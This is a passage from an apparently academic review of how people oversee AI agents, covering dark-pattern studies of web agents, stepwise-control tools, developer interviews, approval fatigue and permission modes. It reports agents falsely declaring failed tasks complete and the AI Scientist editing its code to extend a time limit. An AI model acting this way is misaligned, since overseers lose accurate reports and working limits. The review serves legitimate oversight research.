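The study was too short to show much about complacency. Its participants watched eight recordings in about an hour, whereas people who use agents regularly may stop watching. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 40.2% of survey respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times.

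### Where supervision failed

Tang and colleagues coded 18 reasons why supervisors let a dark pattern succeed. They did not sort these by Norman's stages, but most fit one fairly well:

| Reason | Times coded | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|
| Missed details in the reduced view of the page | 3 | Perceiving |
| Followed the agent's messages instead of the page | 2 | Perceiving |
| Thought the request was normal from past experience | 4 | Comparing |
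| Agreed with what the agent did | 4 | Comparing |
| Disagreed with the agent but was swayed by emotion or popularity | 2 | Comparing |
| Felt pressed to share data and saw no alternative | 2 | Execution |
| Was less vigilant because an agent was doing the work | 1 | Unclear |

By this count, people more often judged the agent's action acceptable than failed to see something, so narrowed attention is only part of the explanation. The table gives some support to prediction 2, that each missed error belongs to one stage, but the assignments are debatable. For example, someone who thinks a request is normal may have misunderstood it, which would be a failure of interpreting. People also gave these reasons afterwards and may not have known why they overlooked something.

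The hidden data-sharing clause doesn't fit the three stages of evaluation well, because it was not in view. Operator did not scroll through all the terms, and people watching a recording could not scroll for themselves. Some supervisors stopped the task because they noticed Operator had skipped the terms. They could do this without seeing the clause, but they had to know there was something to check. Programmers looking for a silent defect have a similar problem.

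Participants were often quick to stop the agent when it did something unexpected. This fits prediction 4, that people hold back from corrections whose effects they cannot foresee, because the effect of skipping a task is easy to foresee. But participants also did not have to finish the tasks they skipped, whereas a real shopper who stops an agent still has to buy the paper towels. Tang and colleagues counted stopping as success and did not report how often participants stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

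### How newer agents handle such pages

Developers have replaced all the models in this study, but manipulative pages still affect newer agents. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns. The patterns steered agents to the unwanted outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. The conference version, *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents*, reports that larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

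In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend when they tested agents in mock online marketplaces. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a manipulative version with features such as sponsored listings, delayed prices and low-stock warnings. All the product information was true, and exactly one product was best for the user. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the neutral version and 17.3% on the manipulative one. With little reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general shopping marketplace, more reasoning raised its score on the manipulative version from 51.7% to 90.0%. The two benchmarks used different models, tasks and measures of success, so they don't settle whether more capable agents are generally safer on such pages.

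Agents can also grant more access than a task needs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, asked agents to complete tasks that required a permission, such as access to photos or files. On neutral pages, GPT-6 Luna chose the narrowest sufficient permission 88% of the time. When the page highlighted a broader permission and selected it in advance, this rate fell to 40%. The agent completed every task in both conditions, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the difference. Asking GPT-6 Luna to check its choice against the needs of the task raised the rate from 40% to 98%. The same instruction raised the rate for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, only from 12% to 26%.

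A web agent can take the right action and still cause a result the user didn't want, because the page is manipulative. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, give the example of an agent that correctly clicks "checkout" after the website has added a warranty to the cart. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 29.5% of single dark patterns, and for at least one pattern in 54.4% of tasks that combined several. Yang and colleagues built a tool that checks for such results before the agent acts and changes the page to prevent them, for instance by removing the warranty. It reduced the two rates to 4.5% and 14.7%.

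These three studies from 2026 tested agents without a human supervisor, so it is unclear how many of the failures a person would have stopped. A warranty in the cart or an overly broad permission is visible on the screen, so an attentive supervisor could object to it.

Other failures would be much harder to catch by watching. In the hardest marketplace that Li and colleagues built, the agent chose from 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. With extensive reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of runs on the neutral version, but in none of 50 runs on the manipulative one. In all 50 manipulative runs, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements. A supervisor would have seen a sensible purchase, and would have had to search the other pages to find the better product.

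## Steering an agent through its plan and its steps

People who watched recordings of Operator could only pause a recording or skip a task. Many other agents let users edit the plan before work starts, or correct one step without redoing the rest. These controls narrow the gulf of execution, so studying them can show whether people oversee agents better when they can intervene earlier and more precisely.

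Sadra Sabouri and colleagues used Norman's gulfs to design such an agent, which they describe in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Spreadsheets are a hard case because a cell shows a number and hides the formula that produced it. The researchers first watched eight people work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse with a simple Excel agent. It paused at each step, explained what it was doing, highlighted the affected cells and let the user correct it. The users had five kinds of difficulty:

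| Gulf | Difficulty | Users, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Could not ask why the agent had chosen one option over another | 3 |
| Evaluation | Could see which cells had changed but not the formulas behind them | 4 |
| Execution | Hesitated to edit a step because they could not tell what would change in later steps | 5 |
| Envisioning | Struggled to turn their goals into instructions | 3 |
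| Envisioning | Did not know what to question or what else to try | 8 |

This sorting is debatable. Subramonyam and colleagues counted not knowing what output to expect as part of the gulf of envisioning, so the hesitation over edits could belong there too. Not knowing what to question is much like the problem of the programmers who could not find a revealing test when they were trying to evaluate code. This is a problem for prediction 2 (each missed error belongs to one stage), because two judges could easily assign the same difficulty to different stages.

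The hesitation over edits is the most direct support so far for prediction 4, that people hold back from corrections whose effects they cannot foresee. But users of this first agent also could not undo a step, and someone may hesitate over an edit they cannot reverse even if they can roughly predict its effects.

### How PISTA pauses and branches

The researchers then built PISTA, an Excel agent meant to remove all five difficulties. Before it starts, it lists its planned actions and the decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. The user can edit the list of decisions.

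PISTA pauses when it changes data or formulas, or when it makes a choice that affects later steps, such as summarising the data in a pivot table instead of with formulas. It groups the small operations in between into one step because users of the first agent had found very small steps tedious. At each pause, a side panel shows the formula, the range of cells it reads, the cells it writes to and a short explanation. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks one formula instead of 500 highlighted cells. The user can also ask questions or request edits, and the panel suggests some of both.

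Suppose PISTA calculates each customer's expected revenue in step 2, totals it by priority in step 3 and colours the totals in step 4. At step 4, the user notices that step 2 used the wrong probabilities and goes back to correct it. PISTA starts a new branch from the corrected step and regenerates steps 3 and 4. It keeps the original branch, and the user can switch between the two by clicking on a diagram of the steps.

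Branching lets users safely try an edit and go back if they don't like the result, but it doesn't help them predict what the edit will do.

### What changed for sixteen users

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a baseline agent. Each task had five requirements. The baseline was PISTA without its special features, so it changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done.

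| Measured result, average per person | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the last two differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. The difference in requirements met is about one extra requirement for every seven people. The count of problems found includes those that PISTA pointed out, so it doesn't measure only what people noticed on their own. Participants also sent fewer prompts with PISTA than with the baseline. The baseline average was 4.00, but the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19.

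The result for explanations is better evidence that PISTA helped people understand the agent's work. Part of the gain may be recall, since PISTA had just shown them the formulas and described each step. Their final spreadsheets were not noticeably better.

Participants' opinions were much more favourable. They rated PISTA as more helpful and easier to guide, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Several said its list of decisions had revealed discrepancies they would have missed. One participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. The researchers present this trust as a benefit, but it could also be the start of complacency.

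### Does oversight require taking part?

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires "active participation in decisions as they are made", and that better tools for reviewing finished work are not the answer. Their experiment can't establish this, because nobody in it had such a tool. The baseline gave people a summary, while PISTA gave them pauses, formulas, explanations and suggestions. A fair test would need a third group that saw the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished. If that group found as many problems as the PISTA users, the pauses would be unnecessary.

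*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested participation on a larger scale. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups, which took part in planning, execution, both or neither. Participants in planning edited the agent's plan, and participants in execution approved, corrected or replaced each action. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's agents use, and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks for which its plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

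The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result:

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
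| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Participation made no significant difference on average, but it helped with particular faults. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. People could fix this by splitting the step, but only before execution began, so everyone who took part only in execution failed.

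In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, so editing the plan could not prevent the error. People who approved each action before the agent took it did significantly better, but more than three quarters of them still ended with a wrong result.

Participation also did harm. When people edited the three correct plans, the plans' average quality fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, people who edited the plan got significantly worse results than those who left it alone.

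### Plans that look right

He and colleagues found that plausible but flawed plans misled people. They asked participants whether they trusted that the plan could lead to a correct outcome. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and group. The plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that they could see no room for improvement.

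The measure is too harsh because it counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time without any help, so people who trusted it were mostly right. The correct plan for the trip led to a correct result only 6% of the time, yet the researchers counted trust in it as justified. People were most clearly misled in the currency task, where the plan could not work and between 80% and 89% of those unable to edit it still trusted it.

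To see what was wrong with that plan, a person had to remember from the tutorial that the agent performs one action per step, which is part of a mental model of the agent. Knowing about currency exchange would not have helped, and a clearer presentation of the same plan probably would not have either, unless it showed which action each step would produce.

The study also tested whether taking part helps people judge the result. After each task, participants said whether they trusted the result, and in all four groups their answers matched its actual correctness about 65% of the time. Approving every action gave people a chance to repair mistakes but did not make them better at telling whether the finished work was correct. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that oversight requires participation.

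An earlier experiment with more skilled users suggests the same. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people data analysis tasks on which the AI always failed without help. Each person used an ordinary chat and two interfaces with editable assumptions and plans, one of which went step by step. In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished when a mistake remained, and the researchers gave them a hint. This happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times with one editable interface and 8 times with the step-by-step one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People felt significantly more in control with both editable interfaces than with the chat.

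### Why people hold back from corrections

These studies give mixed support to prediction 4. One participant in the data analysis study preferred the chat because they knew how a prompt would affect the AI but could not tell what changing an assumption would do, which fits the prediction well. But other participants avoided edits whose effects they could foresee. They left early steps alone because changing one would make the system regenerate everything after it and discard their later edits.

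In He and colleagues' study, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, although the interface did not show how a step would turn into an action. They had little to lose because the money and flights were imaginary, and the researchers had taught them to edit plans and paid a small bonus for good plans.

Behaviour in the PISTA experiment also fits poorly with a strong form of the prediction. Many people said they were reluctant to correct the baseline agent because it might redo everything and break the spreadsheet, yet they sent it more prompts than they sent PISTA. With PISTA, 15 of the 16 participants used branching, typically three times, which suggests that people explore more freely when they can go back. The researchers did not test local edits without branching, so the effect of branching alone is unknown.

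Losing track of an agent can make people intervene more. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers stopped a coding agent early in 39% of the responses in which it took more than three actions, and in 9% of shorter ones. Longer responses also gave them more time to stop it, but one developer described being uncomfortable when edits became impossible to track. Stopping the agent is a crude correction, but its immediate effect is easy to foresee.

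Reluctance to edit therefore seems to depend on how much harm a bad edit would do as well as on whether people can foresee its effect. To separate the two, an experimenter could give one group an undo button and another group a preview of each edit's effects. In *Feedforward in Generative AI*, Min and Xia (2025) propose such previews, including an extra cursor that shows where a web agent will click next. They presented the designs for discussion and did not test whether people made more or better corrections with them.

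### Settling the goal first

If a vague goal prevents people from evaluating an agent's work (prediction 5), an agent that helps people settle their goals before it starts should also help them evaluate what it does.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested an Excel agent with a planning mode that asks questions about the task and then proposes a plan. Twenty-four people each used the agent with planning for one open-ended task, such as making a budget or choosing a holiday, and without planning for another. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With planning, 14% of their requirements emerged after they had seen the agent's changes to the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it.

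The finished spreadsheets were nevertheless similar, and people were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with planning and 23 without). Planning took longer, 10.4 minutes on average compared with 8.8. People who started with a vaguer goal apparently worked out what they wanted by looking at the spreadsheet and asking for changes. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked a web agent to buy toothpaste likewise only realised that they cared about the brand when they saw the agent choosing the wrong one.

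This counts against the simplest form of prediction 5, as do the restaurant orders that people changed after seeing the menu. The prediction may still hold for choices that users never see or never think to question. Kumar and colleagues did not point out doubtful choices afterwards and ask whether people had noticed them, so their study can't show whether it does.

Their study also shows that feeling in control is only weakly tied to using the controls. Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, but 14 praised being able to edit it. Designers may have good reasons to offer controls that people rarely use, but they shouldn't count those controls as oversight.

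### A task of hundreds of steps

Stepwise control takes attention as well as time. In He and colleagues' study, people who edited plans reported more mental demand and frustration, and people who approved actions reported more effort. Those who did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the planned 30. The PISTA researchers did not measure completion time. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI".

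But checking at intervals can save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when an agent should stop for a check. Frequent checks take time, but a late check leaves more steps to search for the mistake and more work to redo. In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with scheduled checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early, but when it came late, they took slightly more time than they saved.

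The best schedule of checks depends on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the method placed a check at nearly every step when the agent had a 70% chance of getting each step right, and a single check at the end when the chance was 99%. Small risks add up over a longer task, though. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 16 steps without a mistake about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶), but 300 steps only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

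In the simulation, a check took 10 seconds, inspecting a step for the mistake took 3 seconds, and redoing a step took 10 seconds. With those times, the same method puts checks about 12 steps apart in a long task, or roughly 27 checks over 300 steps. If the agent were right 99.9% of the time, checks would be about 38 steps apart, and eight would be enough. Stepwise control like PISTA's could therefore work for a task of hundreds of steps only if it paused far less often than once per step.

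Even this schedule is optimistic, because it depends on people recognising every mistake when they check. Most people who approved the agent's actions in the trip task did not get a correct itinerary. The schedule also depends on every mistake being repairable, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. People may also read the twentieth request less carefully than the first. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard this approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to confirm actions. Zhou and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how quickly approval fatigue develops.

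## Developers supervising coding agents at work

The people in these experiments spent about an hour on tasks set by a researcher, whereas developers who use agents in their jobs decide for themselves what to hand over and how closely to check it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 such developers, held in the summer of 2025. All used agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

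The developers described setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The researchers warn that this division partly reflects their own questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a task.

### Four kinds of oversight and the stages of action

Some developers spent a lot of time on an agent's settings before giving it any work. One had a list of things it must never delete, and another kept revising a file of standing instructions about the project. Others left the settings alone. Several felt they had little real control, and one used an agent that another team had configured.

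When planning, developers agreed with the agent on the structure of the program and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. One developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. The hard part was knowing how much to spell out, because a colleague would infer requirements, such as security, that an agent may overlook.

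Developers rarely watched agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. When developers noticed a mistake partway through, telling the agent about it often didn't help. One said they had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked, while others barely checked prototypes. Code they had not written took longer to understand. They also had to review it again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. They made these corrections even though they could not foresee the effects, contrary to prediction 4, which is that people hold back from such corrections.

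| Kind of oversight | Example | Closest stages | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Listing files the agent must never delete | Specifying an action, carrying it out | There is no task yet, and often never a result to evaluate |
| Planning together | Splitting a feature into functions | Forming an intention, specifying an action | The developer evaluates a plan before anything has happened |
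| Watching | Noticing that a run is taking unusually long | Perceiving, interpreting | Little |
| Reviewing | Reading the changed lines | Perceiving, interpreting, comparing | Running a test is an action |

Setting limits is the worst fit for Norman's sequence, which starts with a goal and ends with a result that the person can compare with it. A developer who forbids deletions wants to avoid losing files in any task, including those nobody has thought of yet. If the agent never tries to delete anything, the developer sees no result and cannot tell whether the rule worked or was never needed. Setting limits fits better in Sheridan's list of a supervisor's jobs, which Baum and colleagues use. There it counts as teaching the machine, a job separate from monitoring it.

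### When the plan is right and the work is not

Samir Passi, who helped to analyse the interviews, also studied a computational biology laboratory with Ranjit Singh for the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did routine work, such as calculating a statistic or updating a file of results. They examined the agents' outputs, traces and logs afterwards instead of watching them continuously. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report that an agent could appear to have finished a task when it had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or used a flawed reference.

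The difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does has been called the *goal-plan-execution gap*. The agent turns the goal into a plan and then the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. Unlike Norman's gulfs, which lie between a person and a machine, this gap lies partly within the agent's own work. Even if a user words a request well and approves a sound plan, the agent could still carry it out badly.

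A limit set beforehand can also fail without the user noticing. In 2024, Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system that ran its own experiments under a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who had set the limit and looked only at the final result could have believed that the limit had held.

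Passi and Singh also distinguish an agent's *working* from a scientific *method*. Biologists have to justify how they got a number, so a correct number that an agent reached through improvised steps may still be unusable. In such cases the goal covers both the process and the result, and the supervisor has to check both against it. This supports Terry and colleagues' decision to define a separate gulf for the process.

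Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can observe what it does and can control it. This agrees with the interviews, but Passi worked on both, so neither independently confirms the other. Fieldwork in a laboratory can show how a failure goes unnoticed, but not how often.

### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped with the amount of code by taking shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it had done. One of them looked at the plan and the end result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." In Norman's terms, these developers compared a plan with their goal without perceiving much of the work, which left them most exposed to the goal-plan-execution gap.

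Others took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Several recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests, and one thought nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted. The silent-defect experiment shows the weakness of this shortcut, since every planted silent defect passed the required tests.

A third shortcut was to skim the code. One developer looked over the functions' names and inputs and asked the agent about any function that seemed unnecessary. This can expose unnecessary code, but not a wrong calculation inside a function the program needs.

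Developers also trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". The expertise explanation predicts this, because the developer could see all the code but had little basis for judging it. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

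The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They did not examine the developers' code, so the interviews can't show which shortcuts let mistakes through. Skipping a full reading is common. In the survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only a quarter of developers said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it.

### Less work, but more of it is checking

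In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) measured what changes when people hand over more of the work to AI. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, but had never used a coding agent, worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, and the students ran the code themselves. OpenHands edited files and ran programs on its own. The tasks included fixing bugs in large open-source projects and analysing data from the web.

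| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's effort on correct solutions | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time on correct solutions | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The gain in correct solutions is large, though these models are now well out of date. The saving in effort is less certain. When students used the agent, the researchers counted as effort only the time between the agent stopping and its next action after a new message. This excluded time spent watching the agent work and any final check that the student did not follow with a message. The comparison also covers only correct solutions, and nobody solved the data analysis tasks with Copilot, so the two averages come from different mixes of tasks.

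The students reported less mental effort with the agent, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, a preference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They always ran Copilot's code themselves, but tended to ask the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed. One asked which folder the changes were in. The agent thus made execution easier, but the students relied more on its own account of the work when they evaluated it.

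*When Help Hurts*, in the CHI 2026 map, reviews an experiment by Guangrui Fan and colleagues on the strain of checking AI output. Sixty people worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared in-code suggestions, a chat window, structured prompting and no AI, using the same language model for all three kinds of help. AI help reduced workload, shortened the tasks and improved correctness. It also created new work, which the researchers measured with an index of *verification load* that combines failures, the time until the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches.

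Stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and verification load accounted for part of the rise. It is hard to tell which caused which, because tired people probably also pause more and make more mistakes. The index is also a limited measure of oversight, because someone who accepts everything without looking would pause and switch very little. A low score could therefore mean that checking was easy or that no one checked. The study lasted one session, with a small check the next day, and it tested assistants, not agents that work through many steps.

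Many developers also find that coding agents reduce their workload but are demanding to supervise. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervising activities very or extremely demanding. Half of the respondents reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

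People seem to vary in whether they check more or less as they gain experience. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that the balance of work shifted towards verification. But one participant said that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking".

### Permission settings as modes

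A coding agent's permission settings are modes, like those of an autopilot. Suppose a developer types "rename this function and run the tests":

| Setting | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Plan only | Describes the changes it would make |
| Ask each time | Asks before editing files and before running the tests |
| Accept edits | Edits the files, then asks before running the tests |
| Run without asking | Edits the files and runs the tests |

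A developer who believes the agent will ask before acting, when it is set to act without asking, has made the same kind of mistake as a pilot who misreads a mode code. The opposite mistake usually only wastes time, since the agent waits for an answer.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026, unless the user had chosen another mode. In auto mode, a classifier approves actions for the user. The company announced the change inside the product, but a developer who missed the notice and expected to be asked before every command would have been wrong about which mode was active.

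Auto mode's rules can also surprise developers in less obvious ways. Because auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, a developer who left the agent running overnight may find that it stopped early. A more serious surprise can occur because auto mode suspends broad "allow" rules, such as one that permits every Python command, only until the user leaves auto mode. A developer with such a rule who switches to "ask each time" to supervise more closely would therefore let Python programs run without either the classifier or the developer checking them.

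Like Rushby's forecasts about the MD-88, this forecast is based on the written rules. It does not show that developers make the mistake. Usage logs cannot show whether they do, because the logs record which mode was active, not which mode the user believed was active. At least some users know little about the settings. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they used the default and had "not messed around with the configurations too much".

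### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point reduced the number of requests they saw by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

The approval rate alone can't show that many users click through without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If two requests in every hundred deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive user approves 98%, close to the 100% approved by someone who never reads. To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests deserved refusal.

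Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was making the case for its new default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized how late each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw many requests before that command may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

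Interruptions are another possible measure of attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approval more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and concludes that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

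The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could mean that experienced users watch more closely. It could also mean that they approve fewer actions individually, since someone who approves each action can refuse it when asked and has less need to interrupt. An agent that runs freely may also do more in a single turn, which gives the user more to object to. Interruptions reveal only the problems that users noticed, so a low rate is equally consistent with good work and with a user who isn't watching.

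In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons developers gave for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers apparently supervise the direction of the work more than the safety of each action.

### A gulf, fatigue or saved effort

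Approving nearly every request can be sensible. If reading a request properly takes 15 seconds and one request in 2,000 would do harm, a developer spends more than eight hours reading for each harmful request (2,000 × 15 seconds). That much reading isn't worthwhile if the harm is a file they can restore in a minute, but it is if the harm is the loss of a customer database. Developers who were saving effort sensibly would therefore read more carefully when more was at stake.

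The survey gives mixed evidence that developers review agents' actions more closely when the risks are higher. Developers were least likely to skip close review for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without it, compared with 36% for access to the internet and connected tools. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review *more* often than the others. So did developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents. Among these developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

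Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy used more of the other safeguards that could make it reasonable to skip requests. They also found no clear link between reviewing code carefully and reviewing actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening for careless, duplicate and automated answers.

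Fatigue or complacency probably explains the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. The requests looked the same throughout, so the two gulfs predict no change. The experiment can't separate fatigue from complacency, because testers who had seen more harmless requests had also been working longer. Neither explains why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, before they had much time to tire. Low stakes and habits from earlier use of such tools may each explain some of that.

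The gulf of evaluation may explain some of it too. A permission request often shows a shell command, and the developer has to work out what it would do to the project. A plan is closer to how the developer thinks about the goal, and users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. That contrast fits Hutchins, Hollan and Norman's account of directness. But plans are also rarer than permission requests, and people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something added.

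An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by showing every tester the same dangerous command after the same number of harmless ones. Half would see only the command, and half would also see its effect in plain words, such as "deletes the customer database". If the second group refused much more often, the gulf would be a large part of the problem. If both groups kept approving, making the request clearer would not be enough, and developers would do better to ask people fewer questions or let software decide.

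## Agents that report success after failing

An airliner's mode display normally takes its letter codes from the autopilot's actual state, so a pilot who reads and understands them knows which mode is active. Norman's account of evaluation assumes that someone who perceives a display and interprets it correctly learns something true. An AI agent's final report may not meet this assumption, because the agent writes it about its own work. The participant whose agent miscounted the items in a shopping cart understood the log, but the log was wrong.

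An agent makes a *false completion claim* when it reports finishing a task that it has failed. *MCAIR* (2026) defines this by comparing a judgement based on the final report with one based on the recorded actions. The claim is false if the report implies success but the actions don't support it. The agent need not have intended to mislead anyone.

### Seventy-one failures and no admissions

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) counted such claims on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates an Ubuntu desktop. One task required the agent to brighten a dim picture on the second slide of a presentation and save the result under a given name. A program then checked the saved file.

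The agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus model. It checked whether a task was possible, wrote a plan, and then had up to 100 steps to carry it out. It fully solved 290 of the tasks and averaged 82.9 out of 100, above the human reference of 72.4.

In 64 of the 71 runs that failed, the agent ended by declaring the task done. Six of the others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the seventh. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. The software accepted all 64 false claims without checking them, and only three of the claims mentioned any obstacle.

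The agent had often noted its difficulties along the way. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later declared the task done. Such phrases appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs, but also in 131 of the 290 successful ones.

A completion claim was still some evidence of success, since 267 of the agent's 331 claims were true. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, but those made after more than fifty steps were right only 41% of the time. People who rely on these claims are therefore most likely to be misled after long runs, which are also the hardest to review.

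The agent's instructions partly explain why it never admitted failure. It was supposed to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible. But it was also supposed to use the command for declaring failure only after unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and not to question the earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks, and in four of them the agent worked out that the task was impossible but deferred to the check. The instructions are a weaker explanation for the 61 false claims that mentioned no obstacle, because the agent could have declared the task done and still described the problem.

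*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) offers two explanations for similar behaviour in agents that act in simulated environments. An agent may misjudge the state of the task, or it may report success as its default way to stop. If the second explanation is right, agents should admit failure more often when the software gives them an easy way to do so. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlling robots ended a task with a single command that also stated whether they had succeeded. Three set-ups correctly reported failure in 14 of 20, 14 of 38 and 12 of 41 failed attempts. The models and tasks also differed from those in the desktop study, so the command may not be why these agents admitted failure.

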